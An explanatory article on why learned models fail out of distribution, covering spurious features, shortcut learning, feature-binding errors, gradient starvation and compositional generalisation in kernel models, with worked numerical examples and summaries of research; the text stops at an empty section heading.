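# Spurious feature combinations and out-of-distribution failure in learned models

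## Two ways for a model to combine features wrongly

In machine learning, developers fit a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a model that names the animal in a photograph, a developer collects photographs with the right names, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Such models often do very well on new photographs of the same sort and much worse on photographs of a different sort. They do worse partly because of how they combine features, which are properties of an input that a model can detect and use, such as a colour, a shape or a turn of phrase.

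A model can combine features wrongly in two ways. It may rely on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training, such as the grass under a cow, and fail when that feature is missing. Or it may detect every feature correctly but assign one to the wrong object, so that it answers "red square" when shown a green square and a red circle. Researchers usually call the first problem spurious correlation and the second the binding problem, though some researchers trace both to a single defect.

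### Coloured shapes

Suppose a model classifies small pictures, each containing one coloured shape, as "square" or "circle". If the model is a neural network, the picture passes through layers of simple units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The list of activations at a layer is that layer's representation of the picture. In the simplest case, one unit responds to the outline and another to the colour, although real networks usually spread each feature over many units. The last part of the model, the readout, turns the representation into an answer. Often it just multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "square" if this weighted sum is positive.

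The training distribution is the source of the training pictures, including how often each pairing of colour and shape turns up. A distribution shift occurs when the model is used on pictures from a different source, which are then called out of distribution. These pictures need not contain any new colours or shapes. If every square in training was red and every circle green, a green square is out of distribution because that conjunction of colour and shape is new, even though the model was trained on thousands of green things and square things.

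Suppose that half the training pictures show squares and half show circles, and that smudging makes the outline misleading in one picture out of five. Suppose also that 95% of the squares are red and 95% of the circles are green. Classifying by outline is then right 80% of the time, and classifying by colour is right 95% of the time. If smudges and odd colours occur independently, the best weights for the readout are the logarithms of the odds that each cue is right, about 1.4 for outline and 2.9 for colour. A green shape with a square outline scores 1.4 − 2.9 = −1.5, so the model answers "circle", which is correct for about 83% of such training pictures. If colours are instead assigned at random, a green shape with a square outline is a square 80% of the time, but the model still answers "circle". Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the outline rule would have stayed at 80%.

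### Core and spurious features

Outline in this example is a core feature and colour a spurious one. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give the terms an exact meaning by splitting the input into two parts and stating one condition for training and one for use. Writing y for the label, the conditions are:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
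- in use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but afterwards it does not. A square outline alone makes the label "square" 80% likely. In training, that probability rises to 99% if the shape is also red and falls to 17% if it is green. Once the painter colours at random, the probability is 80% whatever the colour. A shortcut is a rule that relies on the spurious feature.

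The split is unusually clear in the field Tanaka and colleagues study. Their models use statistics of a numerical problem's values to predict which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on it. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale without changing the order cannot affect their performance. But it reduced one model's R², the share of the variation in performance that its predictions account for, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to statistics that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both the original and the stretched problems.

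The definition is narrower than ordinary usage. If the core feature settles the label completely, no other feature can add information to it, so nothing counts as spurious. Yet models still take shortcuts in that situation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape alone was enough to tell them apart, but the network used location and dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved. The strict definition also doesn't fit a cue that reverses. If the painter began to prefer green squares, colour would still add information to a smudged outline, but in the opposite direction. Most researchers would still call location and the reversed colour spurious, in the looser sense that each helps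 to predict the label in training and then stops helping or misleads.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a related definition based on groups. It sorts the training data by both label and spurious attribute, which for the coloured shapes gives red squares, green squares, red circles and green circles. This grouping is useful because average accuracy can hide failures on a single group. The colour-led model above scores 95% on the training pictures but gets every green square wrong. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. The paper's definition is less precise than its grouping, because it calls the spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label, which cannot be literally true of training data in which the attribute predicts the label well. The successor survey, *The Clever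 Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better explanation, calling such features spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

That leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides which shifts matter. If the painter never changes habits, colour is the better cue, and a model that ignored it would make four times as many mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise a hospital-specific metal token in X-ray scans. By combining the token with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the detector predicted reasonably well at the original hospitals but poorly at new ones. Whether the token was spurious depends on where the hospital administrator meant to install the detector. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

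Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers use the word "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but only 12 of the 287 papers they classified relied on causation. The most common objection to a correlation was that it fails to generalise to unseen data (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), harm (80) and difference from human judgement (53), with some papers counted more than once. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. The moon affects both the brightness of the night and the range of the tide. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but a forecaster could use it to predict tides fairly well. Relevance can also depend on which labels are permitted. In ImageNet, a standard collection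 of labelled photographs, a picture of an angler holding a fish is labelled "tench", and the angler counts as irrelevant because there is no label for anglers.

Bell and Wang observe that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say which distributions a model should generalise to. This is the most awkward finding for the formal definition, because the second of the two conditions above has no definite meaning until those distributions are specified. No model can satisfy it for every possible distribution, since every correlation fails in some distribution.

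### Misweighted evidence: a cow on a beach

Geirhos and colleagues use "feature combination" to mean what cognitive scientists call cue combination, in which several sources of information each influence a single judgment. The characteristic error is giving a source the wrong weight, which can happen even with only one object in view. A model makes this error when it labels the lone green square "circle".

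The best-known real case is in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For a third picture, also taken by the water, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow". The service failed to identify the animal when the surroundings that usually help were missing or suggested something else, which is a different mistake from assigning the cow's features to the sea.

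The labels alone do not show that the weights were at fault, since the service may never have detected the cow's own features in that setting. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) reports both situations in tests that pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points across 35 models. In one of these models, some errors occurred even though many image patches pointed to the right object. Only these errors are misweighting in the strict sense, because in the others the model showed little sign of the object anywhere.

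A change of background does not always explain all of the errors. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, each of which has a nearly constant background. Its error rate was 19% at familiar camera locations and 41% at new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting also differs between locations, and cropping does not remove that difference.

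### Binding errors: a red square that was never there

A model describing a picture of a green square and a red circle might answer "red square". That colour and that shape are both in the picture, but they belong to different objects. People make the same mistake under some viewing conditions, and psychologists call it an illusory conjunction.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate two things a model has to get right. The feature code lists the features present in a scene, and the object code lists the objects. A green square with a red circle has the same feature code as a red square with a green circle, "red, green, square, circle". If those two scenes are equally likely, the feature code leaves one bit of uncertainty about the objects, and a representation that contains nothing beyond the feature code cannot resolve it. Huang and colleagues define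 the binding information in a representation as all the information it carries about the object code. To measure how much of that goes beyond the features, they subtract the information the representation carries about the feature code.

This arithmetic also shows that a binding error requires at least two objects that differ in both colour and shape. If there is only one object, "red" and "square" must both belong to it. A red square beside a red circle also allows only one pairing, provided that the model registers that there are two objects.

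Unlike misweighting, this failure can't be repaired by changing the readout's weights. Better weights would repair the classifier that calls a green square a circle, because its representation includes the outline. They would not help a readout whose input is a bare feature list, because both two-shape scenes produce the same list and must therefore get the same answer. Real models can fall between these cases. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that encodes an image and a caption separately and scores how well they match. CLIP reliably ranks the colours and shapes in a scene above absent ones, but does poorly at ranking the objects in the scene above false pairings of the same features. Yet a small model trained on either the image encodings or the text encodings alone can recover the objects. Both sets of encodings therefore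 contain the information about which features belong together, but CLIP loses it when matching images to captions.

A model can wrongly answer "red square" because it assigns the circle's color to the square, which is a binding error, or because most of the squares in its training data were red. Changing the picture can distinguish these causes. If the circle is removed, a binding error will disappear, but an error caused by the training data will remain. If the circle is instead painted blue, a binding error should change the answer to "blue square".

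Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, ran a similar experiment with fruit and vegetables on an early version of CLIP. When asked for the colour of a single item, CLIP was almost always right. When shown a lemon beside an eggplant, it called the lemon purple, and across such pairs it gave the other item's colour about 80% of the time. When the items had unnatural colours, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. A plausible explanation is that both errors contributed. Without binding, CLIP would have had no basis for choosing between the colours. Because the question mentioned the lemon but not the eggplant, the strong association of purple with eggplants would then have led CLIP to choose purple.

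### One cause or two?

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a single cause, the inability to flexibly bind information into separate objects, leads neural networks to learn surface statistics, generalise poorly and break under distribution shift. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, offer some support. When they cut each object out of its image before classifying it, accuracy on several benchmarks with misleading backgrounds rose to nearly 100%, provided that the system picked out the right object, which remains difficult. But removing a misleading cue would help whatever made the model rely on it. The lone green square is also a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Its colour belongs to the square, so a model with perfect binding could still call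 it a circle.

A model can also fail to bind features because it has learned a shortcut based on a spurious one. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small language model on lists of coloured shapes, each paired with an item, and asked which item went with a given colour. The model was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but 37.2% accurate on longer ones. It had been linking colours to shapes by their position in the list, which was the spurious feature. After further training with images, which have no fixed reading order, accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

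A more promising candidate for a common cause is what training rewards. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, analyses models like CLIP, which learn by scoring the right caption above a wrong one. Ignoring the pairings raises such a model's training loss by at most (π + π′) log 2, plus a term that is tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. Here π is the rate at which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap ("a blue car and a red dog" for a red car and a blue dog), and π′ is the rate at which a randomly chosen wrong caption happens to contain the same words. If the two rates add up to one in a thousand, the first term is about 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. Similarly, for the painted shapes, a rule that ignores outline is wrong only on the 5% of training pictures with the unusual colour. In both cases, the training examples that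 would expose the faulty rule are rare. Consistent with this, Uselis and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch learned to bind unfamiliar pairings once their training data covered enough combinations. However, Lo also proves that in one family of codes the signal for binding shrinks with each level of nesting, a limit that better incentives would not remove. It is still unclear whether rarity in the training data explains both failures, or explains shortcuts and only part of the trouble with binding.

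## Why training favours cues that later fail

Some shortcuts are the best rule the training data allow. In the coloured-shape example, suppose there is less smudging than before, so that the outline matches the label 90% of the time. Colour still matches it 95% of the time, and the two cues err independently given the label. The best readout weights are again the log-odds, ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for outline and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for colour. With only two cues, the one with the larger weight determines the answer whenever they disagree, so the best possible classifier gives the same answers as one that uses colour alone.

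Colour and outline disagree on 14% of the training pictures, and colour is right on about two thirds of those. The classifier therefore relies on colour and scores 95% in training, but it scores 5% if the painter then reverses the colours. Outline alone would have scored 90% in both settings, so relying on colour gains 5 points in training and loses 85 after the reversal.

Neither more data from the same source nor a larger network would help, because no rule does better on the training distribution. Standard training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, and as Ye and colleagues point out, it takes no account of which attributes are spurious. Better core evidence would help. An outline that was right 96% of the time would have log-odds of 3.18 and would outweigh colour whenever the two disagreed. Two independent core features, each right 90% of the time,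 would together outweigh colour whenever they agreed with each other.

Coloured MNIST, a common test, follows this pattern. The task is to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can match at most 75% of them. Colour matches the label in 90% of one set of training pictures and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained in the standard way scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. The training score is higher than colour alone could give, so the network probably also memorised some of the mislabelled digits. A network trained on greyscale copies scored about 73% on both.

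### When the core feature is perfect

This explanation doesn't work when the core feature alone determines the label. In Geirhos and colleagues' example, shape was enough to tell stars from moons, but the network used location instead. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the cause by studying tasks with as few complications as possible. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label, the spurious feature takes only two values, and the two features are independent given the label.

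The simplest task with a spurious feature has two features, each either +1 or −1, giving four kinds of input. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious feature usually does. The linear classifier with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples, gives the spurious feature a weight of zero. Yet classifiers trained on more realistic versions of the task do use the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the difference to two properties of training data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

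Geometric skew arises because some examples show the core feature more clearly than others. Suppose each picture has an outline score, positive for squares and negative for circles, and colour counts as +1 for red and −1 for green. Maximising the margin means finding the smallest weights that give every training picture a total of at least 1 in the right direction. Thousands of pictures have the usual colours, and the faintest outline among them scores 0.2. Only a few have the unusual colours, and the faintest outline among those happens to score 1.

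A classifier that uses outline alone needs a weight of 5 to bring an outline score of 0.2 up to 1. Using colour as well, it can reach 1 with much smaller weights, 1.67 on outline and 0.67 on colour. The faintest red square gets 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and the faintest green square gets 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. But a new green square with an outline score of 0.2 gets 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier classifies it as a circle, even though a positive outline score always means a square.

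In this example, the examples with unusual colours would need an outline weight of 1 on their own, while the whole dataset needs a weight of 5. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that if q is the ratio of the first weight to the second, here 0.2, the weight on the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1. If q is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the feature lowers an example's total by at least 1.6, enough to turn a total of 1 into an error. If q is 1, the weight cannot be above zero. The researchers did not prove that q is small in real data, but they found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits grew with the number of training examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases.

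Statistical skew comes from how training proceeds. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At first, every example influences these adjustments about equally. In the four-input task, the core weight therefore starts growing at a rate of 1 and the spurious weight at a rate of 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If p is 0.95, the spurious weight initially grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight.

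The exceptions eventually stop this growth. Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the spurious weight levels off at half the cue's log-odds, or 1.47 when p is 0.95. The core weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time, so the spurious feature's relative influence fades very slowly. Halving that influence requires roughly squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

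To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every image in a dataset, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it leaves the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the repeated set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. The researchers also showed that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent, though nonlinear networks can fail for other reasons as well.

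### Simplicity, starvation and availability

One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature. One piece is enough if all high values mean one class and all low values the other, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

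Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the examples. Shuffling the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them, but shuffling the simple one reduced the network's accuracy to chance. They also trained four standard image networks on composite images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. All four used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone.

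Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another test, the simple feature was right for 95% of examples and every complex feature was right for all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature, and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was above 98%, which suggests that they memorised many of the examples for which the simple feature was wrong. Networks trained without the simple feature scored 100% on new data, so there was enough data and capacity to learn the complex ones. The shortcut was not the best rule even for the training distribution, unlike colour in the 90% and 95% example.

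Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer can rely almost entirely on a simple feature, while its weights on a three-band feature barely change from their random starting values. Their definition of simplicity is hard to apply to ordinary photographs, which are not divided into features with known boundaries. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

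Gradient starvation may explain this bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. When the model is guessing between two answers, that probability is 0.5. Once it has learned colour well enough to be 99% confident about a red square, the probability is 0.01, and the effect is one fiftieth as large. The model then learns little about the square's outline from that example, even though the outline is as informative as before.

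Pezeshki and colleagues formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during training. The proof covers only networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their weights.

They also tested a remedy, and the results provide some evidence for the mechanism. Instead of the usual penalty on large weights, they penalised large outputs, which discourages a network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature. Accuracy on the Coloured MNIST test rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the method using the test pictures, as is usual for this benchmark. In a collection of celebrity portraits where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures,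 the remedy raised accuracy at recognising hair colour in the worst group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

The simplicity and starvation explanations do not distinguish excessive reliance on a feature from reliance that the statistics justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. The paper defines shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the reliance of the statistically best classifier. By this measure, the classifier with weights of 2.20 and 2.94 has no shortcut bias, even though it fails when the colours reverse.

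To vary a feature's availability separately from its accuracy, researchers combined two features into a list of 100 numbers and multiplied the contribution of one of them. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When the shortcut's contribution was 64 times as large as the core feature's, nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear networks showed little bias. The researchers also derived this difference for kernel models, which approximate very wide networks. Size had a similar effect in an image network trained on pictures of two coloured objects. The network was biased towards the larger object, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the label better.

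Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against backgrounds of land or water. They made the bird a 99% reliable guide to the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy on these birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. Availability therefore predicted effects that the researchers could test independently, so it is more than a name for whatever a network overuses.

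### A shortcut that suppresses the true rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the full course of training in a small nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. It is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, and neither number alone predicts it. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, the minority group. The remaining numbers are random.

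The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. All weights start small and random. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

Early in training, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. A unit that pushes the answer towards +1 is therefore more likely to switch on when the third number is +1. The signs match after about √(log d)/(η√d) steps, so this happens faster as the input length d grows.

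The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, increasing at each step by an amount proportional to their current size plus the starting scale of the weights. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially at this stage, and the shortcut does not yet suppress them. But the fixed part of their growth is about √d times smaller, ignoring logarithmic terms, or 100 times smaller for inputs of 10,000 numbers. After about log(log d)/η steps, the network's answer to almost every input is just the third number.

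During the remaining and much longer stage, the growth of the shortcut weights slows. Their change at each step is roughly proportional to

η × (shortcut weight) × (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where γ measures how strongly the network's output favours the shortcut's answer, and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ) is the corresponding confidence. Growth would stop when this confidence equalled 1 − λ, the shortcut's accuracy in training. At that point γ is log((1 − λ)/λ), which is the shortcut's log-odds. For a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, it is again 2.94.

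The shortcut now suppresses XOR in two ways. First, the model already classifies most examples correctly, so they change the weights little, as in gradient starvation. This multiplies the main part of XOR's growth by about e^−γ. Second, a ReLU unit can learn XOR only from inputs near its switching point, where the first two numbers determine whether it turns on. When the shortcut weight is large, the third number nearly always determines this instead.

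Without the shortcut, a network of this kind learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with the shortcut, accuracy after the same number of steps approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. A network can therefore fail to learn a rule even when it has enough examples to learn it.

The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. This keeps the shortcut weights growing throughout the period the theorem covers. If λ is constant, the weights can overshoot the stopping point and start to shrink, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with inputs of 100 numbers and enough exceptions, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network contained both rules. Methods that retrain only the last layer assume that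 this is the case.

A simplified calculation for a single unit gives some idea of the delay. Once the shortcut has reached its stopping point, XOR grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.28 if 5% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are and 0.014 if 0.1% are. If exceptions are rare, the model may therefore not learn the true rule before training ends, even though the rule is learnable.

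### Failure without a spurious correlation

In every case so far, the feature that fails helped to predict the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can also learn to depend on features unrelated to the label. Suppose every painted picture has a frame whose brightness varies independently of the shape. The frame carries no information about the label, so it is not a spurious feature.

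Suppose a hidden unit is active for 95% of squares and 5% of circles. When a square activates the unit, training raises the unit's weight on the outline and, in proportion to the brightness, its weight on the frame. Circles lower the frame weight only when they activate the unit, so if squares and circles are equally common, there are nineteen increases for every decrease. In a linear network, every unit responds to every picture, so the increases and decreases cancel and the frame gains almost no weight.

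In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, a two-layer ReLU network reaches almost zero loss on the training distribution, but its loss stays high after the background features shift, even though the core features fully determine the label. The background features are never negative in training and never positive in use. This change lowers the total input to a unit, and if the total falls below zero, the unit switches off and stops passing on the evidence from the core features.

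Zhang and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training new "student" networks to reproduce the representations of existing "teacher" networks, such as CLIP, that perform well on unfamiliar images. The students did about as well as their teachers on familiar images. On unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did worse still on two other collections. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this shortfall, because any in the teacher's representations should affect both networks.

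That argument is not conclusive. A student has to match the teacher's representations only on its training images, so it may learn new shortcuts for predicting those representations. A feature that seems unrelated to the label can also conceal a correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. They attributed the fall to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. The theorem shows that contamination can cause failure without any such correlation, but it is unknown how many real failures contamination causes.

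### When imbalance helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which balancing the data until a shortcut no longer predicted the label made matters worse, even though exceptions to the shortcut were no longer rare. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to say whether the sum of five integers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer and tested the models on sequences where it was always wrong.

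The models had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a sequence. The table gives the share of 30 training runs, each from a different random start, that reached 100% accuracy on the test at any recorded point.

| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
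| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement to shortcut saturation. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the model soon answers those examples confidently, and they then contribute little to the weight updates. The exceptions still produce large errors, so they come to dominate training. A two-layer model may have enough capacity to learn the sum rule from them, while a one-layer model keeps using the shortcut. This is gradient starvation, but the outcome differs because it affects only the examples that the shortcut gets right.

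The measurements fit this explanation but do not establish it. In two-layer, two-head models trained at the 90% ratio, the exceptions' pull ended up on average about 17 times as strong as that of the other examples, though this figure varied widely between runs. In one-layer, one-head models, it was about 9 times as strong. But we would also expect a factor of 9 in a model that has stopped improving, because nine ordinary examples balance each exception. A strong pull from the exceptions is therefore not enough to make a model learn the true rule.

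The models trained on balanced data had a 0% success rate because they did not learn the sum rule. They could not have relied on the shortcut, which carries no information at a ratio of 50%. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using integers from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head models succeeded in every run with balanced data. Perhaps an imbalanced shortcut gives a model a partial solution that helps it reach a rule it would otherwise struggle to find. That would explain the difference from the XOR theorem, where the network can learn the true rule in time without help and the shortcut only hinders it.

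Depth helps less consistently than imbalance does. In one test, the task was to find the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was the same remainder for the largest integer. A one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs at its best ratio, while no two-layer model exceeded 27%. Success could also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head models reached perfect test accuracy on the original task at the 90% ratio, but 15 of them later fell back to performance close to the shortcut's.

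## What a model does with a combination it has never seen

Most of the training sets in these studies contained at least a few exceptions to the shortcut, but for many combinations of features, a model has no training examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that most pairings of adjectives and nouns were missing from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. Even plausible pairings, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", appeared rarely or never.

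A model's answer to a new combination depends on how it extends what it learned from other combinations. Compositional generalisation means doing this correctly. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) derived the form the answer must take in kernel models, a simple class of models that also approximates some neural networks.

### Answers from similarity

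A kernel model turns an input into a representation and then applies a weighted-sum readout. Training changes the readout's weights but not the representation.

Suppose the weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs' representations to the weights, so the final weights are also a sum of such multiples. This gives the model's answer f to an input x a second form:

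f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and K is the similarity of two inputs, measured as the dot product of their representations. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ are values that make the answers correct on the training inputs. The answer to a new input therefore depends only on that input's similarity to each training input.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that every input consists of separate components, such as a colour and a shape, and that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red square is therefore equally similar to a red circle and a green square. Under this assumption, a model can generalise only through shared components. If the representation already placed crimson close to scarlet, a model could carry answers over from one to the other without combining anything. The assumption still holds after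 the inputs pass through an infinitely wide network with random weights.

Under these assumptions, the answer is always a sum of the form

f(x) = Σ f_J(x_J), over every J that x shares with some training input,

where J is a component or a combination of components, and f_J is the value that training has given it. The sum can also include a constant. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this property conjunction-wise additivity. For a red square that was in the training data, the answer is the value of "red", plus the value of "square", plus a value for "red square" as a whole. If there were no red squares in training, the last value is missing, and the answer is just the value of "red" plus the value of "square". A red circle in the training data can affect the answer for a red square only through "red", because that is all they have in common.

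### Three pictures and a missing fourth

For example, suppose the similarity of two pictures is the number of components they share, plus 1 if they are identical. Identical pictures then have a similarity of 3, pictures that share only a colour or only a shape have 1, and all others have 0. The extra 1 stands for a part of the representation that responds only to one whole combination. The model trains on a green circle, a red circle and a green square, and is tested on a red square.

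Take the XOR rule first. The targets are −1 for the green circle and +1 for the red circle and the green square, and the correct answer for the red square is −1. If the coefficients of the three training pictures are a, b and c, the model fits the training data when

- 3a + b + c = −1
- a + 3b = 1
- a + 3c = 1

The solution is a = −5/7 and b = c = 4/7. The red square has a similarity of 1 to the red circle, 1 to the green square and 0 to the green circle, so the model's output is 4/7 + 4/7 = 8/7, which has the wrong sign. In training, switching from green to red raised the target, and so did switching from circle to square. The model adds the two effects, but under XOR they cancel.

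Now suppose the effects do add up. The targets are −2, 0 and 0, and the correct answer for the red square is +2. The model's answer is 4/7, which has the right sign but is less than a third of the right size. The table also includes a third rule, in which only shape matters, and shows the answers with and without the extra 1.

| Rule | Green circle | Red circle | Green square | Correct answer for red square | Model's answer | Answer without the extra 1 |
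|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 8/7 | 3 |
| Both effects add up | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 4/7 | 2 |
| Shape only | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2/7 | 1 |

Without the extra 1, the model gets both additive rules exactly right and XOR even more wrong. Increasing the extra similarity shrinks the XOR answer towards zero but never makes it negative.

On larger grids, a model that adds one value for each color and shape could not produce XOR, whatever the values were. Suppose that all four combinations of red or blue with square or star are missing from training, and that the rule makes red squares and blue stars negative, and red stars and blue squares positive. The model's answers for a red square and a blue star add up to the sum of the values for red, blue, square and star. Its answers for a red star and a blue square add up to the same total, which would have to be both negative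 and positive.

This rules out some basic kinds of reasoning. In a task called transitive equivalence, a model learns that A matches B and that B matches C, and has to infer that A matches C. Whether two items match has the same structure as XOR, so a kernel model of this kind cannot generalise on this task. It can solve the similar-looking task of inferring from A > B and B > C that A > C, because it can give each item a rank and get the answer from the difference between two ranks.

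### Memorisation leak

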